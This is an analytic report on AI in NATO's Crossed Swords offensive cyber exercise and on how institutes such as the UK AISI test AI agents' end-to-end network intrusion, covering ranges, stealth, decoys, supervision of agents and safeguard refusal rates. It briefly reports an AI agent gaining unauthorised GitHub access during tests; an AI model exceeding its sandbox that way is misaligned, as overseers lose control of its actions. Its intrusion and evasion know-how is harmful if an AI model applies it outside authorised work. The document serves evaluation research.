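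Cyber exercises in general also lack evidence that participants learn from them. Maennel (2020) writes that claims that exercises are a very effective way to learn practical security are common but unsubstantiated. The European Union's cybersecurity agency surveyed more than 200 exercises and warned, in a passage Maennel quotes in the 2017 study, that reports of lessons learned risked becoming "fantasy documents" because hardly anybody checked whether participants had learned the lessons. The exercises may still teach, since it is plausible that people get better at attacking industrial equipment by attacking it under expert guidance, especially if they have never been allowed to try before.

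The organisers may already be able to test this. Many trainees used to go straight from Crossed Swords to the red team at Locked Shields, where they attacked the same defenders as colleagues who had not attended Crossed Swords. If the two groups had similar prior experience and similar targets, a difference in their success would be better evidence of learning than any of the surveys. No such comparison appears to be public.

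## What have AI systems done in the exercise so far?

At Crossed Swords 2025, headquarters staff tried out AI language models as planning aids. The exercise directors have described this experiment in outline. In 2026, participants used OpenAI's technology to build AI agents for cyber operations. The few public details about these agents come largely from OpenAI. No measurement of how well the AI worked appears to be public for either year.

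### Three questions about AI assistance

AI could help a staff plan an operation, help a human team attack, or carry out an attack alone, and each use calls for a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison that would answer it | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI help a staff plan? | Similar staffs plan the same operation with and without AI | Staff tried it, and the directors reported large savings of time | Not known |
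| Does AI help a human team attack? | Similar teams attack the same range with and without AI | Participants used AI tools, but no results are public | Participants built and tested agents, but no results are public |
| Can an agent attack alone? | Agents attack a range without human help | No sign that anyone tried | No sign that anyone tried |

Evidence on one question can be weak evidence on the others. Blumbergs's red team, for example, needed up to three days to find the messages that controlled an automation company's equipment. An AI model that found them in an hour would greatly help trainees, even if it could never have got into the network on its own. An agent that can complete an intrusion alone might add little to a team of fifty specialists, or might ruin their work by setting off alarms. And if a team succeeds with an agent's help, that doesn't show which of them did the hard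 parts.

### The 2025 planning experiment

Dall and Hladky, the exercise directors, describe the aim as "initial experimentation". They ran openly available language models on their own server, which had limited computing power, and staff questioned the models through a chat page. The exercise documents were unclassified, so they did not need to use their own server for secrecy. A real headquarters would have more reason to do so, because sending secret plans to an outside company's computers is a risk.

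The models worked from a small library of documents that included the scenario, "country books" about the fictional states, and a description of the situation at the start of the exercise. The directors added NATO's joint doctrine for cyberspace operations and the first four phases of the Comprehensive Operational Planning Directive, the manual NATO staffs follow. Those phases run from the first signs of a crisis to a finished plan. The library also included templates for describing a country under standard headings, such as politics, economy and infrastructure.

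The system used retrieval-augmented generation. When a planner asks a question, the software searches the library for relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer questions about an invented country that was not in its training data. If the search misses an important passage, the answer may still look complete.

The staff planned first without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report that the models produced results in seconds that would have taken several hours to compile. They saw a chance to automate parts of the work to speed up the cycle in which a commander observes, decides and acts. But they also found that planners had to know the subject, the documents and the procedures to ask a useful question, and that it took an expert to find the errors and gaps in the answer.

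The gain in speed is plausible, since language models are good at sorting facts from long documents under set headings. But comparing hours with seconds leaves out the time spent checking the model's output. In a hypothetical case where a staff needs four hours to compile an overview, and a model needs thirty seconds plus three hours of checking by an expert, the saving is about one hour. The directors have not published how long the checking took or whether the plans got better.

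The order of the two rounds is a bigger problem. The staff had already worked through the scenario once before they used the AI, so they would probably have planned faster the second time anyway. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI by letting half the staff start with AI, or by using a new scenario of similar difficulty for the second round. Dall and Hladky also don't name the models or say how many people took part. The experiment therefore can't show how much the AI helped. Nor can it show an upper limit, because a stronger model on a bigger server might have done much better.

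The headquarters staff surveyed in 2021 were unclear about their mission and did not share an understanding of basic terms, so compiling information may not have been their main difficulty. A model with access to NATO's doctrine could help with the terms, but it could not give the commander the mandate and rules of engagement that Valtenberg wanted before planning began.

Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* had a stronger design. It compared an AI agent's plans with those of 17 defending teams at Locked Shields 2025, all working from the same scenario and operation order. The comparison covered which systems to defend first and how to divide people and resources among them. Sarjakivi concludes that AI can considerably speed up a leader's decisions but that people and machines still need to work together.

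Even this study does not fully settle whether AI helps a staff plan, because the agent wrote its plans separately from the teams. A staff might improve a machine's draft or accept it too readily. The study also concerns defence, where a team already knows its own network or can at least inspect it, while an attacking staff has to plan around systems it has not yet seen.

### AI tools in the hands of the 2025 teams

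Participants in the 2025 edition also used AI outside the headquarters. Dall and Hladky list AI support for "tactical / technical operations" among the year's innovations, though the experiment they describe is about planning. DeLuca, the Maryland officer, told Hoover that "tactical AI-assisted execution" helped make the exercise feel real. The Maryland and Estonian participants used AI-driven cyber tools and worked on information operations, both of which Hoover presents as unfamiliar to them.

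So human teams had some help from AI in 2025. Neither account names a tool or gives an example of its use, and "execution" could mean anything from explaining an error message to choosing the next target. DeLuca was praising the exercise as a whole, so the praise is poor evidence about the AI.

Dall and Hladky expected more of this. They suggest that experts' knowledge is gradually passing to AI agents, and that "national" agents may one day compete to defend their countries' interests. They think the skills of asking the right questions and judging the answers critically will matter more.

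### Daybreak and the agents of 2026

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving vetted security specialists access to its cybersecurity models. The programme's web page, *Daybreak*, lists several parts besides the models, including Codex, which connects a model to code, tools, tests and human review. A model alone only produces text, and connections like these allow it to act as an agent.

Participants in the 2026 exercise used Daybreak to create and try out agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human control (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*). *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) adds that they also deployed the agents. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators did this with help from OpenAI. If the company's engineers helped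 to build the agents, any result would reflect their skill as well as the participants'.

It is unclear from these accounts what the agents did. The phrase "AI agents for cyber operations" could cover both an agent that summarises reports for a commander and one that searches a railway's network for its controllers. Kovacs places Daybreak within the offensive part of the training, so at least some agents probably helped with attacks. There is no public information about which stages they worked on or whether any of them interacted with the industrial equipment.

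OpenAI presents Daybreak as a programme for defenders, but using it in an offensive exercise meets the condition that the work be authorised, because the range's owner permits the attacks. Much defensive work also resembles attack, since exploiting a flaw is a good way to prove that it matters. OpenAI may still restrict what its models will do, even for vetted users. If it relaxed any restrictions for Crossed Swords, the agents could do more there than the same models could do for other customers.

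These accounts also omit the models' names, which matter because a company's models can differ greatly in ability and a new one may arrive within months. Even a published success rate would be hard to interpret without knowing which model achieved it, what tools it had and how long it ran.

Fox and Lion's statement that participants "evaluated" the agents could refer to repeated runs against a fixed target, with records of each step, or to a discussion at the end of the day, so it is not evidence of a controlled test. Participants building agents during a five-day exercise will also keep changing them as they learn. If an agent fails on Tuesday and succeeds on Thursday, its instructions may have improved, or its builders may have learned where the target is.

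The best public results from Daybreak come from searches for software flaws outside the exercise. Zorz reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the Union's institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them, so specialists wasted little time on false alarms. But the review examined source code and did not test live applications, according to a report by The Defiant that Fox and Lion cite. An attacker at Crossed Swords usually has to find and reach a machine before exploiting a flaw in it, and often can't see the source code.

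A Polish example is closer to the work of a red team. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems. This is good evidence that AI can help skilled people with an important part of an intrusion, but it does not show how much of a whole operation the same models could have done, with or without people.

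### Who approved the agents' actions?

Every account that mentions control of the agents stresses human oversight, but none describes how it worked. A person may have approved each action before the agent took it, or approved a whole stage, such as entering the office network. Or the agent may have acted freely while someone watched and could stop it.

If a supervisor must approve every action and rejects the agent's bad ideas, the supervisor is doing part of the attack, much as a liaison does when giving a hint. The result then reflects the performance of a human team with an AI assistant. If the supervisor only chooses the target and watches, the result is much closer to what the agent can do alone. Anyone publishing a success rate would also need to report how often people corrected the agent.

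An agent's speed also limits how closely a person can supervise it. If it takes ten actions a minute, the supervisor has six seconds to review each one. The supervisor can slow the agent down, which gives up some of its advantage, or approve actions without fully understanding them. The military side of the exercise makes supervision harder because some decisions, such as whether to stop a train or derail it, depend on law as well as technique, and the options may look similar in a list of proposed commands.

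Approving an agent's actions in stages might therefore suit the exercise better. The commander could let an agent explore one network freely but require a new decision before it enters another or affects a physical process. Crossed Swords is a good place to try this because it already has a commander, lawyers and team leaders who could make these decisions under pressure. Teige describes the 2026 edition as a test of the human decisions needed to keep AI-assisted operations under control. It is not public whether the participants tried different arrangements or which worked best.

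### OpenAI as supplier and source

Kovacs and Teige published on 3 November, the second day of the active phase, so they could not report what the agents achieved. The later coverage followed a 17 November post by the supplier, OpenAI, titled *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Zorz's article and Fox and Lion's both draw on that post, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

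A search found no report from the centre on the results. This would be consistent with the year before. NATO CCDCOE's 2025 news list includes notices of a technical test for Crossed Swords and of the exercise's start, but nothing on how it ended. That year the centre did publish closing items for Locked Shields and Cyber Coalition, which are both defensive exercises.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see its work with NATO. In March 2026 it was considering a contract to put its AI on NATO's unclassified networks, according to a source cited in *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says* (Cygnus, 2026). In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support over six months, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). Such subsidies help defenders who couldn't otherwise afford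 the tools, and also create future customers. NATO is still comparing suppliers. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency that runs the alliance's networks, said that experience with the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions".

The most prominent number in OpenAI's post is NATO's use of up to 300 billion tokens a month. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The figure is a maximum, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period. It also covers NATO's work to protect its networks in general, so it doesn't show how many tokens the agents in Tallinn used. Agents use tokens quickly because they often reread earlier material at each step. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at each of 100 steps uses ten million, even if it achieves nothing.

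Kovacs reported the plan for Daybreak two weeks before OpenAI's post, so the company's interest is no reason to doubt that participants built agents. The lack of published results is harder to interpret. A supplier would normally want to publicise a striking success, but the centre and more than forty countries may not want anyone to know how well their attackers' agents work.

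## How is end-to-end intrusion by AI agents tested today?

No results are public for the AI agents that participants built at Crossed Swords in 2026, but institutions that test AI models publish theirs. The most detailed come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before and after their release. AISI gives an agent a goal on an emulated network and lets it work without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in all 12 of its runs in November 2026. Until April 2026, no model had finished even the institute's easier corporate range.

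Strictly speaking, these tests don't yet cover an end-to-end intrusion. The agents have started with some access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain, and nobody has tried to stop them.

### How a test works

Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a machine in the range and returns the output to the model, which decides what to do next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this arrangement for The Last Ones, AISI's corporate range. The agent had Kali Linux, an operating system that includes common security-testing tools, and some additional cyber tools. A long attempt produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold summarized the record as it grew. A summary that leaves out a password may hinder the agent hours later.

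In The Last Ones, an agent tries to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. The evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score each attempt by how far it gets, so even a failed attempt shows where the agent stopped. Software can check the milestones without human judgment, for instance by comparing text the agent submits with text the evaluators hid at that point in the network.

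Each attempt has a fixed budget of tokens, up to 100 million on AISI's ranges. Recent models keep making progress as they use more tokens, and AISI found no plateau below that limit. A failed run therefore shows only that the agent did not finish within its budget.

The evaluators repeat the test because the same model may choose a different route each time. Unlike a human team, an AI agent can start every run with no memory of the last one, but this helps only if the evaluators also reset the range. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research institute RAND, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had made earlier. In a repeated test, progress left over from earlier runs would raise the later scores.

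The range also has to keep the agent in, because an agent that gets out could harm others or find help the evaluators meant to withhold. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns a report in which AISI disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, during its tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy test. Developers also examine whether models respect limits of their own accord. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on obeying restrictions, which covers whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, or decoy, while it works on difficult problems.

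### Why security puzzles are not enough

Before they built ranges, evaluators mostly relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These puzzles were already an advance on graded questions and answers, which made up many evaluations in 2023, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods. According to the talk, AISI decided early to adapt and commission puzzles instead.

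Puzzles are cheap to run, show which skills a model has, and allow comparison with people. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its puzzle suite and estimated the time for the rest. It used these times to calculate the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubles every 4.7 months, based on data up to February 2026. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted and solved nearly all of the suite.

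A model with a perfect score on puzzles can still fail most attempts at a whole intrusion. The suite had six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and without that limit it also solved the sixth every time. On The Last Ones, which tests a whole intrusion, it finished three of ten runs with up to 100 million tokens.

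Part of the explanation is that an agent given a puzzle already knows that a weakness exists and roughly where to look. On a network, most machines don't help an intruder get any further, and the agent also has to remember what it has found, work out which finds belong together and decide when to give up on a route. A puzzle also usually begins in a clean state, while an intruder who crashes a server early on may need that server later.

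*CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security testing company Irregular, is based on a similar observation. Models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or recover from their own errors. The benchmark uses attack trees, which map the possible routes through an operation and the conditions for each step, so evaluators can follow an agent that leaves the most obvious route. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk. Its own observation suggests the opposite, because a test that hides these failures makes a model look more capable of a whole operation than it is.

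Irregular has also extended its scoring method to cover complete operations. *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that an expert may need weeks or months to carry out such an operation, and mentions a recent group of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

As in the invented five-step mission for Crossed Swords, the chances of the separate steps multiply. If an agent has a 95% chance at each of 32 independent steps, its chance of completing them all is

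0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

so an agent that rarely fails at any one step would still fail at the whole intrusion about four times out of five. To finish half of its runs, it would need to succeed at each step almost 98% of the time.

This assumes a single try at every step. An agent that notices a failure can try again, which can greatly raise its chance of success. If each try succeeds with probability p and the agent has up to three independent tries, its chance of passing that step is 1 − (1 − p)^3, because it fails only if all three tries fail.

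| Success per try | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 0.001% | 42% |
| 90% | 3% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | more than 99.9% |

How much retrying helps depends on what happens after a failed try. On a range where nobody is watching, the agent loses only tokens and time. In a defended network, a failed log-in may lock the account or alert somebody who then shuts the intruder out, so there may be no second try. The same agent's results could therefore be close to the right-hand column on an undefended range and much closer to the middle column in a company with good defenders.

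Real steps are not independent either. Many require the same skill, so an agent that can do one can probably do the others. Suppose the 32 steps fall into four groups of eight, and an agent with the skill for a group completes all eight. With a 95% chance of having each skill, it would finish 0.95^4, or 81%, of its runs. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, since one step the agent can't do may keep it from reaching any later step, however many times it tries.

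The simple formula can be very misleading, as the results for Claude Mythos Preview show. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. If every step of The Last Ones were an independent puzzle of that difficulty, with one try each, the model would finish about one run in 24,000, but it finished three out of ten. Many of the steps are presumably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and the agent could try something else when it failed.

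### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Its network is small and weakly defended, and the designers planted a route through it. Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is a seven-step attack on an organisation that uses control equipment. As on the Crossed Swords range, the attacker has to get through ordinary computer systems to reach that equipment.

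| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Small company | Industrial site | Company doing sensitive research |
| Route | 32 steps in 9 milestones | 7 steps | No planted route |
| Starting access | Inside the network | Inside the network | Network access without log-in details, but with more reach than AISI intended |
| Defences | No defenders or defensive tools, no penalty for alerts | The same | Hardened systems and automatic protection, nobody responding |
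| Token budget | Up to 100 million | Up to 100 million | Median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of its ten runs in April and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, so the other seven runs must have averaged about 18. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

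Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its runs did not show how well it could attack the industrial ones. An evaluator who wants to measure industrial skill separately would need some runs that begin next to the control equipment.

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI points out that a model can therefore become noticeably more capable without a new release. Evaluators should name the checkpoint when they publish a score, or outsiders may attribute the result to a different version.

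| Range and model | Complete runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | Autumn 2026 |
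| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | November 2026 |

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to rank models of similar ability. If two equally good models had ten runs each and succeeded nine times in total, the successes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. The evidence that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is better comes as much from Cooling Tower as from The Last Ones. Both ranges are probably too easy for the latest models, given what those models did on a harder range.

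### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a route that nobody planted.

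This is a considerable change from The Last Ones. Designers who plant a route know that the range can be solved and can divide the solution into steps, but they risk leaving hints, because a planted flaw may stand out from its surroundings. Without a planted route, evaluators can't be certain in advance that any attack will work, and expected milestones are much harder to list, so the surest thing to score is the final goal.

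*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had three separately administered parts, one for the company's ordinary business, one for managing the systems and one for research. The protections included a dedicated computer for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agent this objective but no advice on how to achieve it.

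Both of OpenAI's Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so leaving it out is reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429. Headlines focused on its best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to coverage that compared those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the test, since building a test and passing it are different tasks. A useful comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network, and AISI has announced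 no such result.

Tests are also much easier to repeat with agents than with people. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs took a median of 15.4 hours, too long to fit into four days one after another, so the institute presumably ran several copies of the network at once. At the median price, a hundred runs would cost around $17,000 in tokens, which is little for a government institute. If all hundred succeeded, the lower end of the interval would rise from 74% to about 96%.

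AISI was most struck that the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes the result more worrying than another solved puzzle, because an organisation can't protect itself from such an agent just by fixing known flaws. Irregular found something similar outside the ranges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

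### What the ranges leave out

In April, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and did not penalise an agent for actions that would trigger an alert. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A later AISI comparison of openly available models with the leading ones listed the same omissions. RAND's own experiments led it to recommend tests with active defenders.

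Zero Energy filled part of this gap. Its systems were hardened, and software on each machine could block suspicious activity automatically. But no security team, human or AI, investigated or responded to the alerts. The agent could keep trying for 15 hours without anyone resetting a password or disconnecting a machine. The result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat fixed protections, but it doesn't show whether the model can avoid someone who is looking for it.

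A misconfigured router also helped the agents by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no log-in details, but AISI treats the test as one in which the attacker already has a foothold. So Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, did not measure how often an agent can break in from outside.

AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored log-in secrets, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This may have made some steps easier, but measuring by how much would require a run on physical computers. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, like those of a company a couple of months behind on updates.

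Zero Energy's network also differed from a real company's in ways that could help or hinder an agent. It was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. An attacker in a large company has more to search through, but is also more likely to find a neglected server or an employee who can be deceived. Zero Energy therefore did not test whether an agent can work patiently through a large network or deceive people.

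The goal was also narrow. An intruder with administrative control of the research systems could probably steal or destroy the research, but the agent did not have to do either. At Crossed Swords, controlling a computer is only a step towards the effect the commander wants. Cooling Tower comes closer to testing an effect because its target is industrial, but its defences are weaker.

AISI also switched off the safeguards with which OpenAI limits help with hacking. This was the right choice for measuring what the model can do, since a refusal would have ended the test before it showed the model's ability, but the scores don't measure what a member of the public could achieve. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve was still not refused, and safeguards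 offer less protection if somebody steals the model or a competitor releases an equally capable one without them.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its classification of dangerous capabilities. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support the rating. They support it for the part of the attack that follows the initial foothold, which is most of the technical work, but they don't show whether the model can break in.

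AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is convincing for ability on the range, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human adviser could all improve the score, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The 12 successes do not establish a minimum for attacks on real companies, where a security team may interrupt the agent at any point. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it expects to test models from other developers too. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

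## What could tests of AI agents take from the exercise, and where does it fall short?

Neither the organisers of Crossed Swords nor the institutions that test AI agents appear to have proposed using the exercise's design for AI tests. The suggestions below are therefore inferences from how the exercise works, except where a named study has already tried the idea. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with decoys and graded hints. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders. Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so the reported success rates are out of date, but the methods are still useful.

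### Goals stated as effects

A commander at Crossed Swords asks the team to stop a train or cut a base's power, and the team chooses how. AI tests usually set a goal on the computers themselves. On Zero Energy the goal was a scrambled password, and Liu and colleagues check markers on each machine to measure an agent's progress. A goal such as "cut the power to the base for ten minutes and leave the hospital's supply on" would also test whether the agent understands what its commands do outside the network. Any route to that goal would count, whereas Liu and colleagues concede that their checks may miss valid routes they did not foresee.

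An AI test would need an independent way to measure the effect. A sensor on the breaker should report over a line that the agent can't reach, because an agent that had taken over the control room's display could make it show anything. Defending teams at Locked Shields have set up dummy services to satisfy automatic checks, and an agent might find a similar trick.

Evaluators can use the effect as the main result and still keep milestones, because a single yes-or-no result leaves out how far the agent got. If nobody has planned a route, the milestones can be smaller effects, such as reaching the control network by any means.

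### Targets that need several kinds of skill

The organisers of Crossed Swords design targets that no sub-team can solve alone, mainly to make people cooperate. One AI model may have all the skills needed, so the same target would test whether it can combine them. Liu and colleagues describe a task that all six of their AI systems failed. The agent had to break into a company wiki, find login details in it, use them to read some source code, and then discover a new flaw in another program. Agents got into the wiki but did not search it systematically. An agent designed for this kind of work also failed.

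Before using such a target, evaluators should look for shortcuts that let an agent skip one of the skills. They should also test each skill separately, or they won't know whether an agent failed because it lacked a skill or because it couldn't combine what it found. Evaluators could also use several agents with one speciality each, like the sub-teams in Tallinn. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let a lead agent create any number of teammates on their harder ranges, and the teammates shared a message channel.

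A long chain of steps can hide what an agent is good at, as it did at first for Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's industrial range. If evaluators start some runs further along, they should report those runs separately, because they have done the earlier steps for the agent.

### More objectives than time allows

At Crossed Swords, the commander has to decide which objectives to give up. It would be useful to test agents on this, because Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. Only 43 of the 156 machines on the study's ranges were part of an attack route. An experienced attacker would have looked first at the machines most likely to be on one.

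A three-day limit does little to constrain an agent that can run many copies of itself, so evaluators should limit total spending as well as time. They also need to assign each objective a value and tell the agent those values. Otherwise, an agent that takes only the easy targets may have followed its instructions.

The ranking may then depend on an arbitrary limit. Recent models keep making progress as their budgets grow, and an agent with a large enough budget has nothing to prioritise. Evaluators can address this by reporting results at several budgets. Liu and colleagues plot success against the number of steps, up to 500 for attacks inside a network. A test of prioritising needs separate runs with each limit, though, because an agent that knows it has only 100 steps may plan differently from one at step 100 of a 500-step run.

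### Decoys

Decoys show whether an agent can tell a valuable machine from a trap. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents repeatedly set off decoys, though some of the same agents could adapt when security software removed their tools. Evaluators who tested only that ability to adapt would have overrated them.

At Crossed Swords, a liaison may rescue a sub-team that spends too long on a decoy. An AI test should leave the agent there, or record the rescue as help. Evaluators should also move the decoys between runs and make them as varied as the real machines.

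An agent may touch few decoys because it did very little. Evaluators can allow for this by comparing the number it touched with the number expected by chance. Suppose a range has 60 real machines and 20 decoys, and an agent connects to 40 machines. If it chose them at random, it would touch about 40 × 20/80 = 10 decoys. If it touches only three, it has probably learned to recognise them, but it may have done so through a flaw in how the evaluators built them, which wouldn't help it in a real company. Using decoys from several makers would reduce this problem.

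### Alerts as a measure of stealth

AISI's earlier ranges did not penalise an agent for setting off alerts. Evaluators could add monitoring like that used at Crossed Swords and record when the first alert came, what caused it and how many separate activities the system detected. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) already reports the time to detection and the cause of detection separately from the number of machines an agent took over.

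The most important change is to hide the alerts from the agent, since the trainees in Tallinn used them to improve their stealth and even to learn about the network. The range also needs ordinary users, because almost any activity looks suspicious on a network without them. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), a study of automated defenders, ran its tests with and without simulated users and counted false alerts against the defenders. Human operators were the best at avoiding false alerts.

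Alerts depend on the detection system as well as the attacker. A company with different detection rules might notice an action that the range's monitoring misses. In eight of ten attacks on an office-style network, the agents that Balassone and colleagues tested took over the defenders' software for managing machines. Activity through such software can look like routine administration. Evaluators can reduce the dependence on one detection system by recording all the traffic and logs and running several systems over them afterwards. This works only if nobody responds during the run, because a response would change what the agent does next.

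Asking other AI models to judge stealth is less reliable. *StealthBench* (2026) tested eight models on 14 tasks and used a panel of three models as judges. The judges agreed about careless handling of login details but disagreed about whether an agent had been too noisy. Agents in the study also made stealth mistakes even when instructed to avoid them, so evaluators can't assume that an agent was noisy only because it lacked instructions to be stealthy.

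### Attribution with a known answer

Like the exercise's organisers, evaluators running an AI test could know who carried out the break-in. They would give an agent the evidence, ask who was responsible, and mark both its answer and the steps it took to get there.

Crimsonia can't be the only suspect, or the agent could guess the answer. The evaluators need several invented groups with plausible motives, some forged clues, and some cases where the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. They should ask for probabilities so that they can penalize a confident mistake more than a cautious one.

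Balassone and colleagues show why the forged clues matter. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, imitate five well-known state-backed hacking groups. In the ten attacks on the office-style network, 55–80% of the techniques they observed appeared in the public profile of the group the agent was imitating. They conclude that AI undermines attribution based on technique. The result only partly supports this, because many groups share techniques and matching a public profile is easier than deceiving an analyst. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the agents. A fairer test would give the evidence to analysts who didn't know an AI was involved.

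The same range can test both intrusion and investigation, because the traces that one agent leaves are evidence for another to investigate. The two scores should stay separate, since an agent could be excellent at intrusion and poor at investigation.

### Crediting a step to the model, its tools or a person

Deciding who deserves credit for a step in a test is a different problem from finding out which country attacked Berylia. Suppose an agent runs a standard scanning program, the program reports a flaw, and a human adviser suggests trying that flaw first. The model chose to run the program and understood the output, but it didn't discover the flaw or decide what to do next, so reporting only a success rate would give it credit for work it didn't do.

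| Possible source of the step | What to record | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its commands and the reasons it gives | Another model with the same tools and help |
| Software tools | Which program produced each finding | The same model without that program |
| A human helper | The time and content of every hint | The same agent without hints |

Liu and colleagues made the third comparison. Their best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside company networks when it received only a starting address, and 46.3% when it received specific hints about weaknesses. A map of the network made little difference to several of the agents, so the content of a hint matters more than the number of hints. Crossed Swords liaisons could record their hints in similar grades, such as a general warning, a place to look and a specific weakness.

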